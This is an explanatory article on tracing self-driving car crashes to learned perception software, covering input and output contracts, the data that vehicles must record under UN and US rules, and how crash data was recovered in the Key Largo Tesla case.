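# Tracing a self-driving car crash to its perception software: recovering what the learned module received and produced, and judging whether the input was legal

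## Why a crash is hard to trace to a learned module

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle. Most systems divide the work among modules. Some of these are learned modules, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules that someone wrote. The usual example is the perception module, which turns camera images, laser scans and radar returns into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a velocity. Nearly everything the car does next depends on that list.

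After a crash, an investigator knows where the car was, how fast it was going and what it hit, but these facts rarely point to a single part of the software. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible causes of the 2018 pedestrian death in Tempe, Arizona. From the description of the collision alone, the software could have missed the pedestrian, detected her but ignored her movement towards the car, planned too aggressively, or sent a faulty control command.

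### The chain and the loop

Take a person stepping off a kerb. The sensors deliver raw measurements. Perception turns them into objects, one of which should be a pedestrian. Tracking links that object to the same object in earlier frames, which gives it a history and a speed. Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future, planning chooses a path and speed that keep clear of it, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. (Where one network does the whole job there is no chain to inspect, a difficulty that the roboticist Karl Iagnemma raised as early as 2016 in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*.)

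These modules exchange many messages. In Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, each module usually runs at least 10 times a second and some run 100 times, as Wan and colleagues report. Together they can produce more than 100 messages a second, and one planning message may hold over a thousand numbers. An investigator studying the half minute before a crash therefore has about 3,000 messages to search.

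The chain is also a loop, because what the car does changes what its sensors pick up next. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that this happens hundreds or thousands of times in a single drive. Suppose perception reports the pedestrian half a second late. At 15 metres per second the car has gone another 7.5 metres, so the next images are taken from closer and the planner has less room. The car brakes harder, its nose dips, and the camera angle shifts. By the moment of impact the outputs of several modules look odd, and most of these oddities are consequences of the late report.

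Different faults can also end in the same crash. A car that fails to stop behind another may have a perception module that missed the vehicle ahead, or a misconfigured control module that never sent the brake signal. Shaw and colleagues count this among the biggest open problems in the field. The symptom also often appears downstream of the fault. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation and Intent Analysis* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apollo car that would not overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although it had the space. A filter in the prediction module, somewhere in 29,000 lines of code, had discarded the correct forecast for the vehicle ahead, which made the failure look like timid planning. The program never halted and printed no error message. Running the scene again may not reproduce the result either, because details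 as small as the order in which the operating system schedules tasks can change the outcome.

### What a square-root routine has and a pedestrian detector lacks

In conventional software, a method called Design by Contract can, in principle, identify which part of such a chain is at fault. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* describes the method, in which each routine has two written conditions. The precondition states what must be true of the input before another part of the program calls the routine, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the output. Eiffel Software treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the routine.

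Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract* gives the example of a square-root routine. Its precondition is x ≥ 0, and its postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals x. If the routine receives 9 and returns 4, the routine is at fault, because 4 × 4 is 16. If it receives −4, the caller is at fault whatever the routine returns, because the contract does not cover negative numbers. In either case, the fault can be assigned from the input and output without reading the routine's code.

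The same check works when one component feeds another. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) give the example of a tax program in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is to blame, since the deductions component handled its input correctly. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal or unwritten. For conventional code, though, an engineer can in principle write a specification when it is needed and use it to assign blame.

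A pedestrian detector might receive a frame from an unlit road at night, with a person in dark clothes at the edge of the headlights, and return an empty list. Whether it should have handled that frame depends on its precondition, which would have to separate acceptable images from unacceptable ones. This is hard to write because an image is an array of pixel values, which, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) observes, does not suit the symbolic languages engineers use for specifications. The postcondition is no easier to write, because it would need a definition of "pedestrian". In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". People learn such categories partly from examples and cannot reduce them to rules.

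A partial specification is still possible. Salay and colleagues offer the condition that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Checking this would catch some false detections, but not a pedestrian the detector missed.

The training data serves as an implicit specification. It gives the right answer for thousands of images but doesn't specify what the module should do with any others. Salay and colleagues note that such a set is necessarily incomplete, and it may have the fewest examples where they matter most, because dangerous situations are rare. Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, called the result a weak contract. A sorting routine sorts its data however strange the data are, but an object recogniser that receives images unlike its test set may produce nonsense, and its advertised error rate no longer holds. Better models have not solved this problem.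 *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives missing specifications as the reason why safety analysis of these systems is hard, and instead uses "perception contracts", which are outer bounds on a module's behaviour over part of its range of conditions.

A crash is harder to trace when several learned modules run in sequence, and Apollo has 18 learned models, by the count that Kästner and colleagues cite. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a much smaller system, a three-part program that writes captions for photographs. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had proposed the blender with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had picked that sentence, so all three contributed to the error. In another case, the researchers corrected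 the detector's word list and the caption got worse, because the later parts worked better with the flawed list. Showing that perception was wrong therefore does not establish that a correct perception output would have prevented the crash.

Without a specification for a learned module, investigators can look for faults by comparing modules with each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a result from the study of multiprocessor computers. If n units test one another, an observer can be sure of identifying up to t faulty units only when n ≥ 2t + 1 and each unit is tested by at least t others (a third condition concerns how the tests connect). If two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but it takes a third to identify a single faulty detector. Five units in a ring, each testing the next, are enough to identify one fault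 but not two, because two different sets of faulty units can produce the same test results. Few cars have that much overlap for every object on the road, and units that make the same error will agree with each other.

### Four possible verdicts

The investigator still has to rebuild the two conditions for the suspected module, as far as the evidence allows. A legal input is one that the module was meant to handle, so a wrong output on it counts as the module's fault. All the legal inputs together form the module's input domain. The interface expectation is the condition that the rest of the system relies on the module's output to satisfy, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *Safe AI* (2022) derives this expectation backwards, by working out the loosest condition on the controller's input that still keeps the car safe and making that the postcondition for perception. The expectation therefore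 need not come from a definition of "pedestrian". Once both conditions are rebuilt, the investigator can place any call to the module in a table.

| | Output as expected | Output not as expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Input legal** | The fault is elsewhere, or the expectation was wrong | The module is at fault |
| **Input not legal** | Look elsewhere | The system used the module outside its input domain |

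A legal input with an unexpected output, such as a 9 read as a 4, is the only combination that shows the module is at fault.

If the input was legal and the output met the requirement, the likely fault is downstream of the module or in the requirement itself. Suppose the module had to report every pedestrian within 40 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and a half-second delay before braking adds 10 more. The module can meet its requirement and the car can still hit someone, because the required 40 metres is too short.

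An illegal input with a bad output is like a call to a square-root function with −4. The analogy with ordinary code is slightly imperfect, because Eiffel Software reserves contracts for relations between software modules and excludes external devices, and a perception module gets its input from such devices. No programmer passed in the night scene, so responsibility falls on whatever let the car drive there: the limits its developer declared, the monitor that should have detected that the car had left them, or the people who approved the route.

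If the input was illegal but the output was still good, the module handled a case it was not designed for and did not cause the crash. Other modules may have handled the same conditions less well.

The table assumes that someone drew both lines before the crash, and often nobody did. Without a definition of legal input, a bad output could mean either that the conditions were exceptional or that the module was defective. The supplier of the perception software has reason to call the dark road exceptional, and the company that runs the cars has reason to call the module defective. Anyone who defines legal input after the crash can always exclude the conditions in which it happened. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that a complete definition is impossible. Anything physically possible can happen on a road,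 so every division into relevant and irrelevant conditions is wrong somewhere, yet engineers need one. For example, a designer may overlook pedestrians on a motorway because the law bars them.

A missing expectation is worse, because the investigator then cannot choose a column. Comparing the output with the world shows only that the module made an error, and errors are routine. If a detector finds a visible person in 99% of frames and runs at 10 frames a second, it will miss a person who is in view for a minute in about six of 600 frames, usually without harm. Kästner and colleagues make the general point that a programmer treats one wrong output as a bug, while anyone who works with learned models expects some wrong outputs. A missed frame shortly before impact therefore proves little until someone establishes how many misses in a row the tracker and planner could tolerate.

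### Finding, explaining and repairing

"Debugging" covers several jobs that are easily confused. Shaw and colleagues separate fault localisation, which finds the element responsible for a failure; explanation, which describes why the failure occurred and how it spread through the system; and repair, which changes the element so that the failure stops. Localisation can end at a module, a single message or a line of code. A learned module has no real counterpart to the line of code, because its behaviour depends on numerical weights and no individual weight has a stated purpose to check it against. Success at one job does not guarantee success at another. For example, a developer can retrain a detector on the crash images until it passes without learning why it failed, and the retrained detector may fail on images it used to handle correctly. A crash investigator mainly needs localisation,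 plus enough explanation to defend that finding.

Little research is available on this. Shaw and colleagues, whose study appeared in January 2026, searched for papers on debugging driving systems from January 2015 to February 2025. Of the 6,641 results, they screened the 2,000 that the database ranked most relevant, kept 117 based on their titles, and ended with 15. By their classification, only five of the 15 address failures in systems already in service. They found no earlier systematic review of debugging, but many reviews of testing. Two years earlier, Wan and colleagues had found more than 30 papers on testing in leading venues over four years, and none on root causes. The figure of 15 depends on a narrow scope, since Shaw and colleagues excluded systems that consist of one network, along with most general work on explaining and repairing neural networks.

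Newer tools have not solved this problem for perception. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a method in which language models form hypotheses about a recorded failure and check them against the messages. It identified the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs, and its mistakes, on these bugs and on artificial faults, were mainly confusions between neighbouring modules. But the faults in the test cases were all in prediction, planning or control, not perception.

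Investigators therefore still have to work largely by hand. They should first find out what the vehicle recorded and secure it before it is overwritten. They then have to put the module's inputs and outputs on one timeline with the car's motion and establish what the downstream modules needed from those outputs. Next, they have to judge whether the input was legal, first against the vehicle's declared operating conditions and then against the data the model learned from. Finally, they should replace the suspect output with a correct one and rerun the software to see whether the car still crashes.

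## What the vehicle must record before a crash

To decide whether a perception module was at fault, an investigator needs its input, its output and enough detail about the software to connect the two. Nobody can collect this information after the crash. Most legally required recorders were designed to show how hard a car hit something and what the driver was doing, so they store little of the module's input or output.

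### What a record of one module contains

The vehicle must first record the raw sensor data, including camera frames, laser returns and radar returns, as the software read them. Each item needs a capture time from a clock that all the sensors share. Every device in a car has its own oscillator, and one that runs fast by 50 parts per million gains 0.18 seconds in an hour. A car at 15 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. If the clocks in the camera and the laser scanner differ by that much, the investigator may match a laser return from one moment with an image from another and wrongly conclude that the perception software made an error. Engineers commonly prevent this with the Precision Time Protocol, which can keep the clocks on a network within microseconds of each other. The car should also log the synchronisation status, because a lost connection lets the clocks drift and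 may itself be the fault.

The vehicle must record more than one timestamp per message. Suppose a camera captures a frame showing a pedestrian, the frame reaches the perception module 40 milliseconds later, and the module outputs its object list 80 milliseconds after that. If the vehicle recorded only the output time, an investigator would date the pedestrian's position 120 milliseconds too late. Recording only the capture time would leave out the processing delay.

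Calibration data gives the position and direction of each sensor. If a camera has turned one degree on its mount, the software will place a person 60 metres ahead about a metre to one side of their true position, which may be enough to put them outside the car's path. Some systems re-estimate these values while driving, so the factory figures may not be those in use at the time of the crash.

The investigator also needs the version of the code, the model's weights, and settings such as the score above which a detection counts. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British transport department, Chapman (2022) warns that regular software and map updates could drastically alter a vehicle's safety performance. A hash, a short number computed from a file, takes almost no storage and can identify the exact weights, provided the company keeps the file.

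The vehicle must also record what the software carries over from earlier frames, such as the tracker's list of objects and, in some networks, image features. If a cyclist came into view 12 seconds before impact and the stored images begin only 7 seconds before, a rerun starts with an empty list and treats the cyclist as new. Its first speed estimates may differ from the ones the car acted on. The car can avoid this by saving the software's internal state when the stored images begin, or by storing enough earlier images for the tracker's estimates to settle.

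The last item is a log of which messages the other modules used. If perception publishes 20 object lists a second and the planner reads the newest one 10 times a second, half the lists never affect the car. If a pedestrian appears in one list but not the next, the investigator needs to know which list the planner read. Messages can also arrive late, or be lost when a queue overflows. The sender's log would still show the pedestrian even if the planner never received that message. Numbering the messages and having each module log the numbers it reads takes a few bytes per cycle.

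### How much data this is, and how to store less of it

Take an illustrative car with ten cameras of 2 megapixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 20 frames a second:

10 × 2,000,000 × 3 × 20 = 1,200,000,000 bytes per second

Ten uncompressed video streams produce 1.2 GB a second, which is 4.3 TB an hour, or about 17 GB for a 14-second window, before any laser or radar data. Eight hours of driving a day would produce 35 TB daily, and a solid-state drive rated for 7,000 TB of writing would wear out in about 200 days. Aircraft, ships and trains must record continuously, as Chapman notes, but their recorders store far less data about controls, automation and surroundings than ten uncompressed video streams would produce.

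Cars therefore have to store less. Each way of doing so rules something out (the volumes below are for the same illustrative car):

| What the car keeps | Volume for 14 seconds | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full frames, only around a trigger | 17 GB | Everything outside the window, and every event without a trigger |
| Full frames, compressed 50 to 1 | 340 MB | The exact input to the network |
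| Frames at half the width and height | 4.2 GB | The exact input, and detail on distant objects |
| Object lists only | 6 MB | Any independent view of the scene |

A car that saves data only around a trigger keeps recent frames in a circular buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which each new frame replaces the oldest. A trigger is a condition, such as a detected impact, that makes the car copy the buffer's contents to permanent storage. Chapman points out that saving only a short window around a rare event leaves room for richer and more frequent data.

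However, copying the 17 GB window at 2 GB a second takes more than eight seconds, and the crash may cut the power before the copy finishes. Chapman warns that an extreme crash can also damage the storage or the trigger's sensors. In February 2026, the UN group that drafts recorder rules agreed on wording about power failures but left fire-resistant storage unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of vehicle regulation documents.

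A fixed recording window can also start too late. In May 2026 the British transport department gave the same group a paper on a crash investigated in the US. The car's first warning to the driver lasted 5 seconds, its second lasted 8, and then a third began. A record starting 7 seconds before impact would have missed the first warning and the start of the second.

Reducing the resolution of stored images affects distant objects most. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall at 80 metres is about 35 pixels high and 10 wide. At half the width and height, the same person is about 18 pixels by 5, and a human looking at the stored image may not be able to tell whether anyone was there.

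Storing only the module's outputs saves the most storage. A list of 100 objects with 50 four-byte numbers each, recorded 20 times a second, comes to 0.4 MB a second. But an empty list looks the same whether the road was clear or the module failed to detect a person standing in it. The investigator can't establish that the output was wrong without other evidence of the scene, and can't judge whether the input was legal because it wasn't recorded.

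Only one smaller format loses no information. Most colour cameras measure a single colour at each pixel, and a processor then fills in the other two. Storing the original 12-bit measurements takes 1.5 bytes per pixel, which halves the volume to 8.4 GB. The investigator then needs that processor's software and its per-frame settings to recreate the images that the network received.

### Why a compressed image can give a different result

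Common photo and video formats save space by dividing a picture into small blocks, representing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding the amount of each pattern. They round most heavily for the fine patterns, which people barely notice. Most also keep less detail in colour than in brightness. Video formats store many frames as changes from neighbouring frames, so an error in one frame can carry into the next. The compressed picture looks the same to a person, but many of its pixel values have changed slightly.

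A detector reports an object only when its score passes a threshold, so slight changes to the input can matter. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, that every weight is 0.0001 in size, and that compression moves every pixel up or down by one grey level. If the changes are unrelated to the weights, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If they all move the score in the same direction, it moves by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. With a threshold of 0.50, the typical movement is enough to raise a score from 0.495 to 0.505, so a rerun on the compressed recording could detect a pedestrian that the car missed.

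Because real networks have many layers, the effect of compression on any particular network has to be tested. An object with a score of 0.95 will probably still be detected after compression. But small, dark or half-hidden objects tend to score near the threshold, and perception is likely to miss these objects before a crash. The tracker can amplify the effect of compression. If it needs three detections in a row to start a track, a changed result in one frame can delay the track by several frames.

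A manufacturer could compress each frame first and run the network on the result, so that the stored copy is exactly what the network received. This adds delay and may reduce accuracy. A simpler precaution is to store the network's outputs next to the compressed images. If rerunning the network on those images reproduces the outputs throughout the window, including the wrong ones, the investigator has good reason to trust the copy. If it doesn't, compression is only one possible cause, since a different chip or software library version can also change the arithmetic slightly.

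### Triggers and the crashes they miss

Chapman divides the events worth recording into two groups. Lagging measures respond to harm that has already happened, such as an airbag deployment, a rollover, an impact on the bodywork or a sudden change in the vehicle's energy. Leading measures respond to signs of risk. Lagging measures miss many minor events but rarely raise a false alarm. When they do, the cause is often a kerb, debris or a bad road surface.

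The event data recorder (EDR), which stores vehicle motion, braking and restraint data around a crash, typically saves a record only when the impact is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision can badly hurt a pedestrian without reaching that threshold. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, warn that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no EDR record.

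Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger a car's event data recorder (EDR), because the impact changes the car's speed very little. If a 1,800 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second strikes a 75 kg person and the two move on together, the car loses 75 ÷ 1,875 of its speed, which is 0.6 metres per second or about 2 km/h. The US rule on EDRs, 49 CFR Part 563, sets the trigger at a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. By the same calculation, the car would have to be travelling at about 200 km/h for the person's mass alone to cause that change.

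Engineers can lower the threshold, which causes more false alarms from kerbs and potholes, or fit sensors that detect a pedestrian's contact with the bodywork. Some crashes will still go undetected. If a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there, two vehicles behind it may collide without anything touching the car itself. Where the software recognises a collision partly from its list of objects, a person missing from the list may also be missing from the crash record.

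A recorder can use other events as triggers. Chapman recommends one trigger for leaving the declared operating conditions and another for starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system's procedure for bringing itself to a safe state, so that investigators can measure the delay between them. Chapman's leading measures also include uncertain detections and classifications, which would be the most direct trigger for perception faults but only work if the module registers some uncertainty. If the network gives a pedestrian a score near zero, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road, so the recorder isn't triggered.

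### The dispute over a time-to-collision trigger

A near miss can expose the same perception fault as a crash, and near misses are more common. A recorder could capture them by saving its buffer whenever the time-to-collision fell below a set limit. Time-to-collision is the time until two objects would meet if both kept their present course and speed. For a car closing on an obstacle straight ahead, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 2 seconds.

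Regulators and industry bodies disputed through much of 2025 whether the new UN rules should require this. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the papers. Britain raised near misses in January, and the European Commission submitted an analysis of scenarios with the engineering firm fka in September. The trade associations CLEPA (European parts suppliers) and OICA (vehicle manufacturers) responded on 31 October with a joint position on the proposed trigger. The Commission filed a formal proposal on 5 November, the standards body SAE sent suggestions on thresholds later that month, and the Commission submitted two more proposals on 2 December.

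By March 2026, near misses were on the group's agenda for a second phase of work, but the concept and its contribution to safety still needed clarification, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the meeting. Regulators also wanted EDRs to sample data 10 times a second instead of twice, to help reconstruct crashes. Industry objected at the same meeting that this would be a burden to implement, but the group adopted the higher rate.

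The Commission has since tested how well time-to-collision separates crashes from normal driving. Its October 2026 paper used SHRP2, a large US collection of recordings of people driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time-to-collision had an area under the curve of 0.832, and the distance to the vehicle ahead did better, at 0.883. A value of 0.832 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, time-to-collision rates the crash as more dangerous 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure.

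That result is respectable for comparing fleets but weak for a trigger, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. Eight hours of driving contain about 2,060 windows of 14 seconds. If the trigger fired wrongly in 1% of them, the illustrative car would save about 21 windows a day, or roughly 350 GB of full frames. With compressed images, the same false alarms would take 7 GB, which suggests that a near-miss trigger could be practical if it saved a smaller record than a crash trigger does.

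Perception faults pose a harder problem for a trigger based on time to collision, because the car normally calculates that time from the object positions and speeds its own perception module reports. If perception never detects a pedestrian, which is the worst case, the car cannot calculate a time to collision and the trigger does not fire. The trigger would work better for late detections, where a person first appears in the object list one second before impact. It becomes unreliable again at very short range because, as Chapman notes, cameras identify objects less dependably within about 2 metres.

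### What the law requires

The most demanding UN rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for on 24 June 2026. They set common requirements for automated driving systems and oblige manufacturers to fit a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records what the driving system did and detected.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted, and takes effect, unless more than a fifth of them do. This timetable is longer than the one in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), where UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect through national law. Each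 country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give notice if it decides it can't (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

The DSSAD records two kinds of data. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the declared operating conditions and starting a fallback procedure. The other is a continuous series of measurements around a triggering event such as a collision, covering the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors, including camera images. The draft had left open whether camera images were compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the April 2026 correction that made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Detected objects were negotiated separately. The European Commission,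 Germany, the Netherlands and Britain proposed text on them and on the precision of the data, and the drafting group approved definitions in February 2026.

Some of the thinking behind the list of data came from TRL, the British research company where Chen and Hynd worked on the question for the transport department. They began with the data that an automated vehicle has available and asked collision investigators to separate what they must have from what would be nice to have. For each essential item they wrote a specification that weighed its value against the burden on manufacturers, and then checked it against existing standards. The scheme covers the following:

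- who or what was in control, and when control changed hands
- the human operator's status and use of the controls
- the system's own braking, lighting and signalling
- the operating environment
- the health of the system and any faults

Chen and Hynd tested the list on plausible incidents. The data were meant for settling who was responsible, understanding the circumstances and revealing safety problems, chiefly by comparing what the system did with what it should have done. Such a record can show that a car failed to brake for a cyclist, but it was not designed to explain why a network gave the cyclist a low score.

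Older rules require much less. The regulation on event data recorders (EDRs), *UN Regulation No 160* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), excludes the location, date and time of the crash. An investigator therefore has no common clock for aligning an EDR record with the driving system's logs and has to match the two by speed or braking. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which mainly stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, and detected collisions. It accepts timestamps accurate to within one second, which is enough to show who was driving but far too coarse for matching camera frames to object lists.

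| Rule | What starts a record | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 (EDR) | A severe impact | Vehicle motion, braking and restraints |
| UN Regulation 157 | A change of control, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a serious fault | Time-stamped events |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same kinds of event, with a fuller record for collisions and other triggers | Time-stamped events, vehicle motion, detected objects and camera images |
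| US Part 563 (EDR) | A speed change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds, or an airbag deployment | Vehicle motion, braking and restraints |

The next version of the UN's rules on event data recorders (EDRs), due in March 2027, may close part of the gap in recording pedestrian crashes, since the drafts include trigger conditions for collisions with vulnerable road users.

China has its own mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024. The Chinese representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's wider national regulation on automated driving builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

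The United States has no equivalent requirement for a DSSAD. Part 563 governs the content of EDRs but does not require manufacturers to fit them. A separate federal order requires named companies to report certain crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) used those reports to study 1,493 crashes in which the automated system was engaged at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. The reports help show how often crashes happen and of what type, but the order does not require companies to store sensor data. In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on capturing and reporting data. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until the end of July 2027.

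### Whether the minimum is enough to rerun perception

For most systems, a recorder that only meets the UN minimum will not let an investigator rerun the perception network on its original input. The images are the main obstacle. A conference talk on 25 June 2026, the day after the vote, addressed how much resolution investigators need. Its programme entry, Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), describes the question as unresolved and under active debate in the international working groups. It also notes that perception systems combine high-resolution data from several kinds of sensor, while the DSSAD is expected to store mainly camera images. A network that takes laser and camera data together can't run properly on the camera images alone.

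Even full-resolution images from every camera would not be enough to rerun the perception software, because the tracker's output also depends on earlier frames. The cyclist who came into view 12 seconds before impact has already been in the tracker for 5 seconds when the mandatory recording window opens. A rerun would also need the tracker's state at that moment, the calibration and the exact model.

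Even the minimum record lets an investigator compare the images with the list of detected objects. If the images show a person in the road and the list has nobody there, the investigator has evidence that the output was wrong and can see some of the conditions in which the error occurred. The images must be sharp enough to show the person, so the resolution debate affects this comparison as well as reruns. The stored list must also match the one the planner used.

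To go further, an investigator needs the logs the company keeps for its own engineers. These may contain the full sensor data, the internal state and every message, but the company decides their format, how long to keep them, and what software can read them.

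## Securing and recovering the data after the crash

After a crash, a company's detailed logs may exist on the computer in the car and on the company's servers. Either copy can disappear while people argue over who may see it. An investigator should keep the car's computers unpowered, copy their storage bit by bit, and write down who held them and what each person did. The investigator should also ask the company for its copy, the records of the upload, and the software that decodes the data.

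Most of these steps went wrong after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at 62 mph with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, not a full ADS, but its data raise the same problems. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a jury awarded them $243 million.

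### The two copies

When a Tesla crashes, its Autopilot computer packs the relevant data into a single archive, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what Autopilot detected and planned. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car sends the archive wirelessly, and Tesla's system unpacks it and spreads the files across its servers.

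After the Key Largo crash, the upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which quotes the trial transcripts but is openly hostile to Tesla. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes this as standard practice for Teslas.

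Unlinking a file removes its entry from the directory and marks its space as free. The bytes stay there until the computer writes something else over them. But many flash devices erase freed space in the background whenever they have power, even if nobody saves a new file. An unlinked snapshot can therefore last for years in a computer that is switched off and vanish soon after someone switches it on.

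### Why the power should stay off

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol removed two computers from the wreck: the Autopilot unit and the media unit that runs the central screen. The parties later disagreed about which one held the snapshot, which is a good reason to take both. Riso couldn't read either one himself. One of Tesla's lawyers arranged for him to take them to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables, where he met a technician, Michael Calafell, on 19 June 2019. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that Calafell usually handled damaged batteries and had no training in forensic data recovery. After about half an hour, Calafell told Riso that the file was corrupted.

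Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that the visit put the snapshot at risk because switching on the Autopilot unit starts automatic processes, which can include a software update, that write to the same storage. Calafell swore that he had never powered up the unit. Tesla later acknowledged that it had transmitted data during the visit, and withdrew his account.

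How much harm this did is in dispute. Moore told Kushner that the computers began overwriting their data as soon as Calafell plugged them in. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. Both statements can be true, since a computer can overwrite some of its free space without overwriting the relevant data.

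An investigator may find the car's computers still running at the roadside. Cutting the power erases whatever is in working memory, but leaving it on lets the car keep writing data, receive updates and delete files after uploading them. A car normally needs only seconds or minutes to save its crash data, so by the time an investigator arrives, leaving the power on usually risks losing more data than cutting it.

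### Copying the storage and recording who touched it

An ordinary file copy would have missed the Key Largo snapshot because it reads only the files listed in the directory. A forensic copy reads every block, including the space marked as free. The examiner then computes a hash of the original and of the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact, and everyone can work on copies while the original stays in storage.

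The plaintiffs got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol in August 2024, more than five years after the crash. To read them, they turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. He objected, telling Thadani and Siddiqui that he would advise exactly that if he wanted to destroy the evidence.

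After the two sides agreed on terms, greentheonly copied the storage directly from the chips in October 2024, bypassing Tesla's extraction software. The copying took about five hours, with Tesla's representatives present. Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service cybersecurity expert, checked each step and made four identical copies for the parties. When greentheonly later opened one of these copies, he found the unlinked data within minutes. He also found log entries showing that the car had sent the snapshot and that Tesla had received it.

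An independent examiner's presence matters because the other side can blame any gap in the data on mishandling. As well as listing who held the computer, a custody record should give the time of every connection and power-up and name the tools and software each person used. Riso testified that he never let the evidence out of his sight at the service centre, yet years later the parties still had to work out whether Calafell had switched the unit on.

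### Asking for the manufacturer's copy

Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash, so Riso could have asked the company for it without involving the service centre. He asked Tesla's lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. He testified that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Riso wrote the letter as instructed and received phone and infotainment logs and one video from the forward camera, but not the snapshot.

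A request for "the crash data" or for items the manufacturer suggests leaves the manufacturer to decide what counts. It is safer to ask for each of the following:

- the complete archive that the car sent, in its original form
- the upload log and the server's acknowledgement
- the index entries for the car, its computer and the trip
- the logs of everyone who has opened, moved or deleted the files

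In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data in 2023. Tesla searched its index for the Autopilot computer's identification number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. But a missing index entry does not prove that no snapshot was sent. The copy from the car gave the plaintiffs the snapshot's file name, hash and server path, so they could request that specific file. Tesla then produced the archive and its access logs, according to Electrek.

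It is less clear why the first search failed. David Shoemaker, who managed an Autopilot team at Tesla, testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the data, most likely in a large batch. The court found that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the deletion removed one copy, or its index entry, and left another copy in place.

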